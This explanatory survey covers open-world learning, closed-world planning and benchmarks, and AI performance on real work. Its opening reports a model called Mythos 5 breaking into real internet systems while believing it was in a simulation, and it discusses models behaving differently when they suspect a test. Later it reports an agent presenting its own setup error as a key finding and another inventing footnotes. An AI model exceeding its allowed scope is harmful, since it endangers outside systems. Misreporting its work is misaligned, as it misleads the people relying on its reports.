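Cutting the internet connection protects outsiders, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Real attackers have internet access, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. A model that notices that it is cut off may also behave differently than it would in a real setting, either better because it suspects a test or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

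Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The break-ins support this advice, because Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. A model that behaves badly while believing it is in a simulation may therefore behave badly outside one too.

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, it took a similar view of some of the October cases but added that people give agents vague tasks every day. A prompt that spells out every limit makes a test safer to run, but the test then reveals little about how the model treats unstated limits.

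## Can a system notice what its model lacks and repair it?

Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as a simulation, even though fresh copies of it could recognise the evidence that the internet was real. To recover from a wrong model of the world, a system has to notice that something doesn't fit, work out which part of the model is wrong, change that part, and act sensibly in the meantime. The parcel robot has to notice that its moves keep failing, work out that the problem is in the corridor and not its wheels, add an obstacle to its map, and find something useful to do until the trolley is gone.

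Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, posed this as a research problem called *open-world learning*. An agent starts with expertise that works. Its environment then undergoes a sudden, lasting and unannounced change, and the agent performs worse. The agent has to find out, from limited experience of the new conditions, when the change happened and how to revise its expertise to restore its performance.

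One of Langley's examples is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters an unfamiliar region. Suppose it starts veering to the right. Langley divides the work among four components:

- The *performance* component steers the vehicle and pursues the mission.
- The *monitoring* component compares observations with expectations and registers the veering.
- The *diagnostic* component considers possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them.
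- The *repair* component revises the part of the model that seems responsible.

The diagnosis matters because the same symptom can require different repairs. Langley assumed that most of the agent's expertise still applies after any one change, so the agent can learn quickly by revising only part of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning may need millions of attempts, which is too many for a vehicle with kelp in its propeller.

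### Changes hidden from the developers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the SAIL-ON programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. Its manager, Ted Senator, listed the steps in a slightly different order (DARPA, 2019): recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt the response, and only then update the model.

In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA objected that researchers usually tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. SAIL-ON therefore separated agent design from evaluation design. According to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, ten teams designed agents and six designed evaluations, with a firewall between them. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, CartPole and image recognition. By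 the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty. In chess, for example, the board might gain columns, or every piece might move forward one square every three turns.

In each trial, an agent worked through a series of ordinary games or tasks. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a change, which then stayed. A baseline agent with no means of handling novelty went through the same trial. Three measures covered detection: how often the agent reported a change only after it had happened, how long that took, and how often it raised a false alarm. Two ratios covered performance:

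reaction = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% afterwards, while the agent wins 45% afterwards. The agent's reaction score is 0.75, so it has not fully recovered. Its improvement score is 0.6, where 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline.

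*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one Monopoly agent. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The changes introduced a new class of thing, altered an attribute, or altered how the game represented something. Each cell gives the share of changes the agent detected, then its win rate:

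| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class | 40% / 71% | 47% / 65% | 48% / 29% |
| Attribute | 90% / 70% | 90% / 94% | 75% / 62% |
| Representation | 52% / 75% | 32% / 78% | 32% / 82% |

The agent won 76% of its games when nothing was changed. Its detection rate had little relation to its win rate. It missed two thirds of the hard representation changes but won those games more often than the unchanged ones. It detected nearly half of the hard class changes but won only 29% of those games, while the best rival won 43%.

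Another Monopoly agent, in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), detected 73.8% of the hidden changes with no false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall when it missed a change, so some of the missed changes may have required no response.

Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the programme as a whole. Some agents coped well without adapting, because their methods did not depend on whatever had changed. Describing a novelty also did little to help agents adapt to it, which fits poorly with Langley's division of labour, in which diagnosis guides repair. One possible reason is that the agents had to describe novelties in a vocabulary agreed with the evaluators, and knowing that a change concerns "interactions" gives an agent little guidance on how to respond.

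The tests were also only partly open, even with the firewall. The specific changes were unknown, but the teams knew the general types of novelty, and the simulators could produce only certain changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) reports that the Monopoly evaluators also periodically released small sets of novelties they had already used, to help the teams improve.

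### Repairing a model of a pole on a cart

Piotrowski and colleagues, whose work SAIL-ON partly funded, built a planning agent for CartPole that repairs its own model. After each attempt to balance the pole, it does the following:

1. It simulates its plan in its own model to get the sequence of states it should have observed.
2. It compares this sequence with the states it did observe and calculates an inconsistency score.
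3. If the score exceeds a threshold, it searches for changes to the model that would lower the score.
4. It uses the repaired model to plan the next attempt.

The inconsistency score is

C = Σ γⁱ ‖ observed stateᵢ − expected stateᵢ ‖

The sum runs over the steps i. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less because small sensing and rounding errors build up over time. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score at step 1 but only about 0.0005 at step 50. The score is therefore much less sensitive to a change whose effects appear late in an attempt.

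The search can change seven numbers: the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole, the length of the pole, gravity, the force of a push, and the limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position. Each step raises or lowers one of them by a fixed amount. The program then simulates the same actions in the altered model and recalculates the score. The search stops when the score falls below the threshold.

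Piotrowski and colleagues compared this agent with a planner that never repaired its model and with two reinforcement learning agents based on deep Q-networks (DQN), one of which kept learning. They changed the physics at the seventh attempt and averaged the results over five trials. The change hurt the planners less than the DQN agents, and the repairing planner returned to its best performance in about 20 attempts. The DQN agent that kept learning had to adjust a whole network instead of a few numbers.

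The comparison favours the planner, since its designers had given it the equations of motion and the experimenters changed only quantities on its list. The repairs also did not accurately identify what had changed. Both tests changed two quantities, the pole's length and either gravity or the cart's mass. Of the two repairs that Piotrowski and colleagues give as examples, one only lengthens the pole and the other only strengthens gravity. A repaired model can evidently predict the cart's motion well enough to balance the pole even if it is wrong about what changed, so it might fail at a different task with the same cart.

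*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a fuller system that applies the method to a three-dimensional CartPole, Angry Birds and a Minecraft task. People still choose which quantities HYDRA may repair and set the threshold for each domain. One possible change to the three-dimensional CartPole makes blocks attract the pole. None of the repairable quantities describes this force, so the search could at best approximate it, for instance by changing the value for gravity.

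HYDRA can also act before it can explain a change. In Angry Birds, it shoots a bird at any unknown object, and if its usual order of targets stops working, it moves the first target to the end of the list. In one level, hitting the lower pig first brought down a platform whose blocks then shielded the upper pig. Reversing the order solved the level, although HYDRA had no explanation for why.

### Unknown numbers and unknown kinds

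Two older lines of research build some openness into the model from the start. One drops domain closure, so the designer does not have to list every object. In BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a modelling language that Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues published in 2005, a model gives a probability distribution over the number of objects, along with rules for their properties and for how they produce observations.

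Suppose a building has either one cleaning trolley or two, with equal probability, and each trolley is equally likely to be red or blue. The parcel robot meets one at random on each of four mornings, and it is red every time. With one trolley, the probability of this is 1/2. With two, it is 1/4 for both being red, plus 1/2 × 1/16 for one of each colour, or 9/32 in total. The probability that there is only one trolley is therefore

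(1/2) / (1/2 + 9/32) = 0.64

A blue trolley on the fifth morning would reduce it to zero. The robot didn't need names for the trolleys or a way to tell whether it had met the same one twice. Russell and other colleagues later used this approach to monitor compliance with the nuclear test ban, where a program has to infer an unknown number of earthquakes and explosions from seismic signals. The designer still has to declare the types of object, so a program whose model includes trolleys but not ladders can infer that there are three trolleys, but not that one of the three objects is a ladder.

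Unknown types are the subject of *open set recognition*, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined formally in 2013. An ordinary image classifier divides every possible image among the classes it knows, so it will label a photograph of a ladder "trolley" or "door" even if the image resembles nothing in its training data. Scheirer and colleagues proposed penalising this directly. If f(x) is 1 where a recogniser accepts an input x as belonging to a known class and 0 elsewhere, its *open space risk* is

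∫ f(x) dx over the space far from all training examples / ∫ f(x) dx over the whole space

Training then balances this risk against ordinary errors on known examples, and the recogniser can return "none of these" for anything it does not accept. In 2016, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult gave deep networks an explicit output for unknown classes. In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues found that a well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple threshold could rival the specialised methods.

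HYDRA uses such a threshold in Angry Birds. Its classifier identified all 13 known object types perfectly and reported a possible novelty when its confidence fell below 0.65. But it classified a new orange bird as a red one. It had learned features that separate the known types from one another, which may not separate a known type from a new one. Holder and colleagues describe a newer method that addresses this by searching for additional features when it detects a possible unknown class.

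DARPA noted in 2019 that open set methods worked only for well-defined tasks, such as spotting letters in a set of digits, and did not cover changes in the environment or the goal. An agent that classifies something as "none of these" also still doesn't know what that thing does.

### Asking a language model what is missing

Language models can supply such ideas. An early example is COWP, a planner for service robots that Yan Ding, Shiqi Zhang and colleagues presented in 2022. When something unexpected happens, such as a cup turning out to be dirty, COWP queries a language model about whether the planned action is still suitable and, if not, which other object would do. It then adds the answer to its knowledge and plans again. In tests on 561 such situations from a dining room, COWP completed more tasks than the methods it was compared with. But it treated the language model's answers as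 knowledge, although they were guesses.

HUME, which Xiao and colleagues presented in July 2026, tests the hypotheses that its language model proposes. Each hypothesis comes with a condition that must hold before the robot can test it. For example, the robot can confirm that a drink is in the refrigerator only if it is standing in front of it with the door open, and that the drink is sugar-free only if it is holding the can. The planner assumes that every test will succeed, but it assigns a penalty of 10 to using an unconfirmed object and only 1 to using a confirmed one, so it usually schedules the test first. If a test fails, the language model proposes another hypothesis.

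In a demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It guessed that each button press would add 10 seconds, saw that a press added 5, and corrected its plan. Another robot pressed a light switch, went to the living room, found the light still on, and went back to press the second switch.

Xiao and colleagues compared versions of the planner that handled missing knowledge differently. One test used blocks and machines with unknown effects, and another used eight household tasks in five simulated houses, with three attempts at each. Planners that added nothing to their model consistently failed. Those that treated guesses as facts did much better, and those that tested their guesses succeeded most often and reached the goal most directly. The ranking was the same whether a classical planner or a language model made the plan.

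Checking also did better in tests on a real robot, but each planner made only 15 attempts. The experimenters repeated failed movements until they worked, so the results reflect planning rather than the reliability of the whole robot.

### Changes outside the measurements or the language

The central objection to all these methods is that a system can detect only changes that affect its measurements and can make only repairs that its modeling language can express.

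HYDRA provides evidence that a system can notice some of what its model lacks. One of its monitors predicts the score each shot should earn and reports a novelty if the actual score differs. Mohan and colleagues measured how well the size of this difference separated changed levels from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but 0.53 for a storm that pushed them and 0.54 for a new kind of block. HYDRA's other monitors can catch some of these changes, but designers also chose what those monitors measure.

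Some changes also stay hidden until the agent takes a particular action. The Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) missed several because it never took the actions that would have revealed them. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of Angry Birds tests, even human players took longer to detect changes they could see only by interacting with the game, though they still scored above 80% in most scenarios. An agent can experiment to find such changes, which does little harm in a game but could be dangerous on a road.

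Changes that never affect performance can be ignored only if the measure of performance includes everything people care about. If a robot's goal does not mention vases and a new carpet makes the robot knock them over more often, its score stays the same and a monitor based on the score does not detect the problem.

Researchers have made more progress on the second part of the objection. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) acknowledges that repairing the descriptions of actions can handle only novelties derivable from what the agent already knows, so when its planner gets stuck, a reinforcement learner searches for a low-level routine that gets past the obstacle. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), an agent can open a door that is missing from its planning model by combining basic movements. It doesn't need a term for "door", but its list of movements must include the right ones.

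Another approach is to widen the range of repairs a system can express. Coltrane (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) represents the rules of its environment as an ordinary computer program and searches for small edits to that program. These edits can add a new rule as well as change a number, and an external evaluation found that Coltrane could restore its earlier performance or exceed it.

However, a wider language can slow repair because it allows more candidate models. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, points out that a learner generally needs fewer examples when the candidate models are more tightly limited. If a cart's movements could have any explanation, 20 attempts would not be enough to choose one. Fast repair therefore depends partly on restricting the search, and the question is whether the designers have restricted it in the right place.

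General-purpose models considerably weaken the second part of the objection. They can name almost anything a household robot will meet, and they can rank the explanations because they have learned from text that drinks are more often in refrigerators than in wardrobes. They help less with measurement. HUME could fail by mistaking a fish burger for a chicken burger, and the robot's grip could hide the red button that was supposed to identify a remote control. A model also does not always use what it can recognise, as Mythos 5's run showed.

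HUME also depends on its instructions to indicate what its model lacks. It starts its search for hypotheses from words in the goal that the model cannot yet account for, such as "zero-sugar". An instruction to deliver a parcel contains no such word, so nothing would lead the system to guess that the parcel contains glass. Xiao and colleagues want to use failed actions to identify missing concepts too. A robot could then identify the trolley, which stops it from moving, but not the glass, because it can drop the parcel, pick it up again and still complete the delivery.

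## Why has the field kept working in closed worlds?

McCarthy described the boat with its endless list of possible faults in 1977, and DARPA's SAIL-ON programme on unannounced changes began in 2019. Most planning research in the 42 years between used closed formulations, although researchers knew roughly what they were leaving out. Part of the reason is that planning is mathematically very hard even with a complete model.

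### What a fixed list buys

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied the form of STRIPS that uses only simple facts and proved that deciding whether such a problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for everything else in PSPACE, and nobody has found one. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

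Planning is difficult partly because even the shortest plan can be enormous. Suppose a robot faces a row of switches, all off. It can turn a switch on only if every switch to the right is already on, and doing so turns those switches off again. The robot is in effect counting in binary, so with n switches it needs 2ⁿ − 1 steps to get them all on. Three switches take 7 steps, and fifty take about 10¹⁵, or 36 million years at one step per second. Yet a program needs only a few thousand bits of memory to work out whether the goal is reachable with fifty switches. It tries each possible halfway state, checks whether the robot can get there from the start and from there to the goal, splits each half in the same way, and keeps reusing the same memory.

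Without a limit on the number of objects, planning becomes *undecidable*, which means that no program can correctly tell for every problem whether a plan exists, even with unlimited time and memory. David Chapman proved a version of this in 1987. A robot that can always fetch another sheet of paper and can write and erase symbols can carry out any computation. Whether it can reach its goal may therefore depend on whether a computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always answer that. A planner can still find a plan if one exists by trying every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, but the search never ends if there is no plan.

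Domain closure therefore turns a question that no program can always answer into one that a program can answer slowly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some closed problems are undecidable too. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that it is undecidable whether a partially observable MDP with a short, fixed list of states has a policy that reaches the goal with more than a given probability, if there is no limit on steps. Researchers kept working on such problems anyway and settled for approximations.

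A fixed list of facts also helps planners search. Bylander found that planning is easy if actions never delete facts. In this simplified world, the parcel robot is still in the mail room after it enters the corridor. Because the list is fixed and facts only accumulate, a program soon runs out of new ones to add. HSP, a planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, used the simplified version of each problem to estimate how far every state was from the goal, then searched the real version in the most promising direction. Planners built on this idea solve many problems far too large to search exhaustively.

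### Sharing a small world

Around 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT proposed studying *microworlds*, deliberately simplified worlds that they compared to a fairyland because almost any statement about one would be false of the real world. The best known was a table with coloured blocks. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss the table in typed English, carry out requests such as picking up a red block, and explain why it had moved something. The table existed only inside the computer, so SHRDLU had a complete record of it and was the only program that could move the blocks.

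Blocks also let research groups compare their planners by running them on the same problem. One such problem, named after Gerald Sussman, starts with block C on A and B beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that finishes one half of the goal before starting the other has to undo its work, whichever half it starts with. The right plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

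Success with blocks did not persuade all of the field's funders. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a survey to help the council decide which AI work to support. The council published it with comments by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because of a "combinatorial explosion", the growth in possibilities that the row of switches illustrates. British funding for AI then shrank to a few universities. McCarthy replied that researchers already knew about the explosion, and that Lighthill had left no place for AI as a basic science of problem solving.

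Much of the work that followed Lighthill's criticism went into expert systems, which covered narrow subjects such as diagnosing infections, although the criticism could have pushed the field towards open problems. Sceptical funders want to see results, and results are easier to show when a task has clear limits.

The planning competitions made fixed worlds standard in the field. Drew McDermott, who co-created the Yale shooting problem, organised the first in 1998, and the language PDDL was created for it. Every planner received the same files, and the organisers compared how many problems each solved, how fast it solved them, and how long its plans were. Because the files contained all the information about each problem, the ability to ask questions or discover objects would not have improved a planner's results.

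In 2004 the organisers loosened the format by adding a contest in which actions had uncertain effects. But the top performer, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities. It planned as if each action would have one particular outcome, and made a new plan whenever something else happened. Critics answered that the problems had been too forgiving, because an unexpected outcome seldom left a planner stuck, so a program lost little by ignoring the probabilities.

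Reinforcement learning got its common format in 2016, when OpenAI released Gym. Each Gym environment defines its possible observations and actions in advance. Its two main functions are *reset*, which returns the world to a starting state, and *step*, which takes an action and returns an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the attempt is over. Any learning program could run on any environment, from CartPole to Atari games. Later that year OpenAI released Universe, which let agents use ordinary games and web pages through a screen, keyboard and mouse. These ran in real time, so researchers could not speed them up as they could a simulation, and OpenAI later dropped the project. Gym, under new maintainers, became the standard. Test suites for language agents, such as WebArena and τ-bench, kept the same pattern of a prepared world and an automatic score.

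Even a fixed world did not guarantee comparable results. Peter Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that two sets of five runs of the same learning algorithm, differing only in their random numbers, could produce results so different that they seemed to come from two different algorithms.

A more basic complaint concerns what the scores mean. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks treated as general measures of progress, such as the image collection ImageNet, lack *construct validity*, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything. Its rooms hold odd categories, including one for carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. They argue that the benchmarks resemble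 this museum, in which somebody chose the rooms. They don't object to benchmarks for particular tasks, so their criticism still allows a comparison between two planners on the same files, but not the inference that a system with a higher score is more generally capable.

### The dissenters

Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* that a microworld is not a small piece of the everyday world. Buying, owning and lending make sense only against a shared background, so nobody could assemble that background by joining microworlds. SHRDLU, for example, could record that the user owned a block, but Herbert Simon, who was no ally of Dreyfus, observed that the program's only test of ownership was whether the block carried the label "owned".

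Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, reached a similar view by filming people using a photocopier. The copier's help system inferred what users were trying to do from the few actions it could detect, such as button presses. Two people could be confused but still press buttons that fitted the expected plan, and the machine would continue as if nothing were wrong. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people consult plans while acting, but that plans do not control what they do. For example, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids but relies on skill once in the water.

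Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build a program along these lines. Chapman had just proved that planning can be undecidable, which may have made an alternative more attractive. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It made no plans and kept no list of named objects. It tracked things by their role at that moment, such as "the bee on the other side of this block", and reacted to them. Pengi played in close to real time, though not very well. It was also tested in a closed world, since it took the positions of objects from the game instead of recognising them in a picture.

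Rodney Brooks insisted on working in real rooms. He complained that AI researchers did the difficult part themselves, by deciding which few features of a scene mattered, and left the program the easy part. McCarthy had made a similar point about reducing the missionaries puzzle to three digits. Brooks built robots from layers of simple reactions, with avoiding obstacles at the bottom and wandering above it, and used the world as "its own best model". One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002.

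A parcel robot of this kind would steer around the cleaning trolley even without a term for trolleys, which the planner could not do. But it would have no reason to handle the parcel gently, because its sensors cannot detect the glass inside. David Kirsh raised this objection in 1991. He argued that reactions suit tasks in which the senses supply everything relevant, but that many human tasks depend on things out of sight. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon added in 1993 that Pengi and Brooks's robots were also symbolic systems, just described differently. In 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that builds a map of the home.

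The defenders' main reply was that every science simplifies. Physicists study frictionless planes, and geneticists study fruit flies. This is a fair defence of the blocks world, but the comparison with physics is weak because physicists can measure friction and add it back to their equations, while AI researchers had no term for everything the blocks world left out. The fruit fly comparison holds only if researchers use the simple case to learn something more general. McCarthy liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, but in 1997, after a computer beat the world champion, he complained that researchers had behaved like geneticists who breed their flies for racing.

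### Games and proofs

Closed worlds have also produced many of AI's most striking achievements. When a game's rules are complete, a program can easily practise against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best language models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

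Formal mathematics is closed in an even stricter way. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the *kernel* can check each step of a proof against fixed rules. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running all 175,187 of its files through Lean's kernel and then using an independently written kernel to check the 1,484,729 declarations the proof depends on. Neither kernel found an error.

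The checkers could not verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies for that on experts, who had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library. A STRIPS operator can likewise fail to match a robot's actual movement, but ensuring that a formal description is accurate is far easier for one line of mathematics than for a building.

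Lean can check a proof reliably and with little effort, and a programmer can train a model by rewarding the proofs that pass. Finding a proof can still be hard, even in a closed world. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites an account of months in which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude, and notes that the checks do not explain the argument.

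### Does closure explain the gap?

Results on ordinary work look very different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. None met the standard for an employee on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

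*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such failures in an October run with slightly older models. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones.

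Closure could explain this. The experiment required enough room to answer, a condition that nobody had listed, as in the qualification problem, and a house style is largely a set of unwritten rules. A benchmark usually either supplies such conditions and rules or doesn't need them.

But some of the gap also comes from the scoring. In the October run, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a task done to that level still counts as failed. The selection of tasks also matters. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so "none" refers only to the tasks that were left.

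Agents sometimes fail even when no information is missing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt in February to have an agent copy a finished article from one website to another. The steps were known and it was clear what counted as success, but the agent invented the footnotes. Epoch's article also suggests that AI companies put more effort into coding because it pays better. By its figures, American software engineers collectively earn about nine times as much as writers.

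A fixed target is not enough for success either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. The measure of success was exact, but the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars.

In closed problems, the system usually has all the relevant facts and somebody can easily check the result, but these two properties can occur separately. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover, has only the second. The AI newsletter Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. Judging a written argument is closer to the reverse, because the system has the full text but no program can confirm the verdict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents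 the latest tests by the evaluation group METR, which include such a task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

| Task | Relevant facts supplied? | Cheap to check? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis in Lean | Yes | Yes | Proved, with expert guidance |
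| Slay the Spire | Mostly | Yes | Over 90% of runs won |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Yes | 99.9% |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Mostly | No | Worse than people |
| Matching a new training technique | Mostly | No, needs costly experiments | At most 15% of the improvement |
| Epoch's own work | No | No | No task up to standard |

In these examples, success is more closely associated with answers that are easy to check than with complete information. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of many attempts, and a program can supply one only where it can check the answer. Six tasks that differ in many other ways cannot prove this explanation, and missing information probably still accounts for some of Epoch's failures. Researchers could estimate how many by giving the models the same tasks with every unwritten requirement spelled out and measuring how much their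 scores rise.
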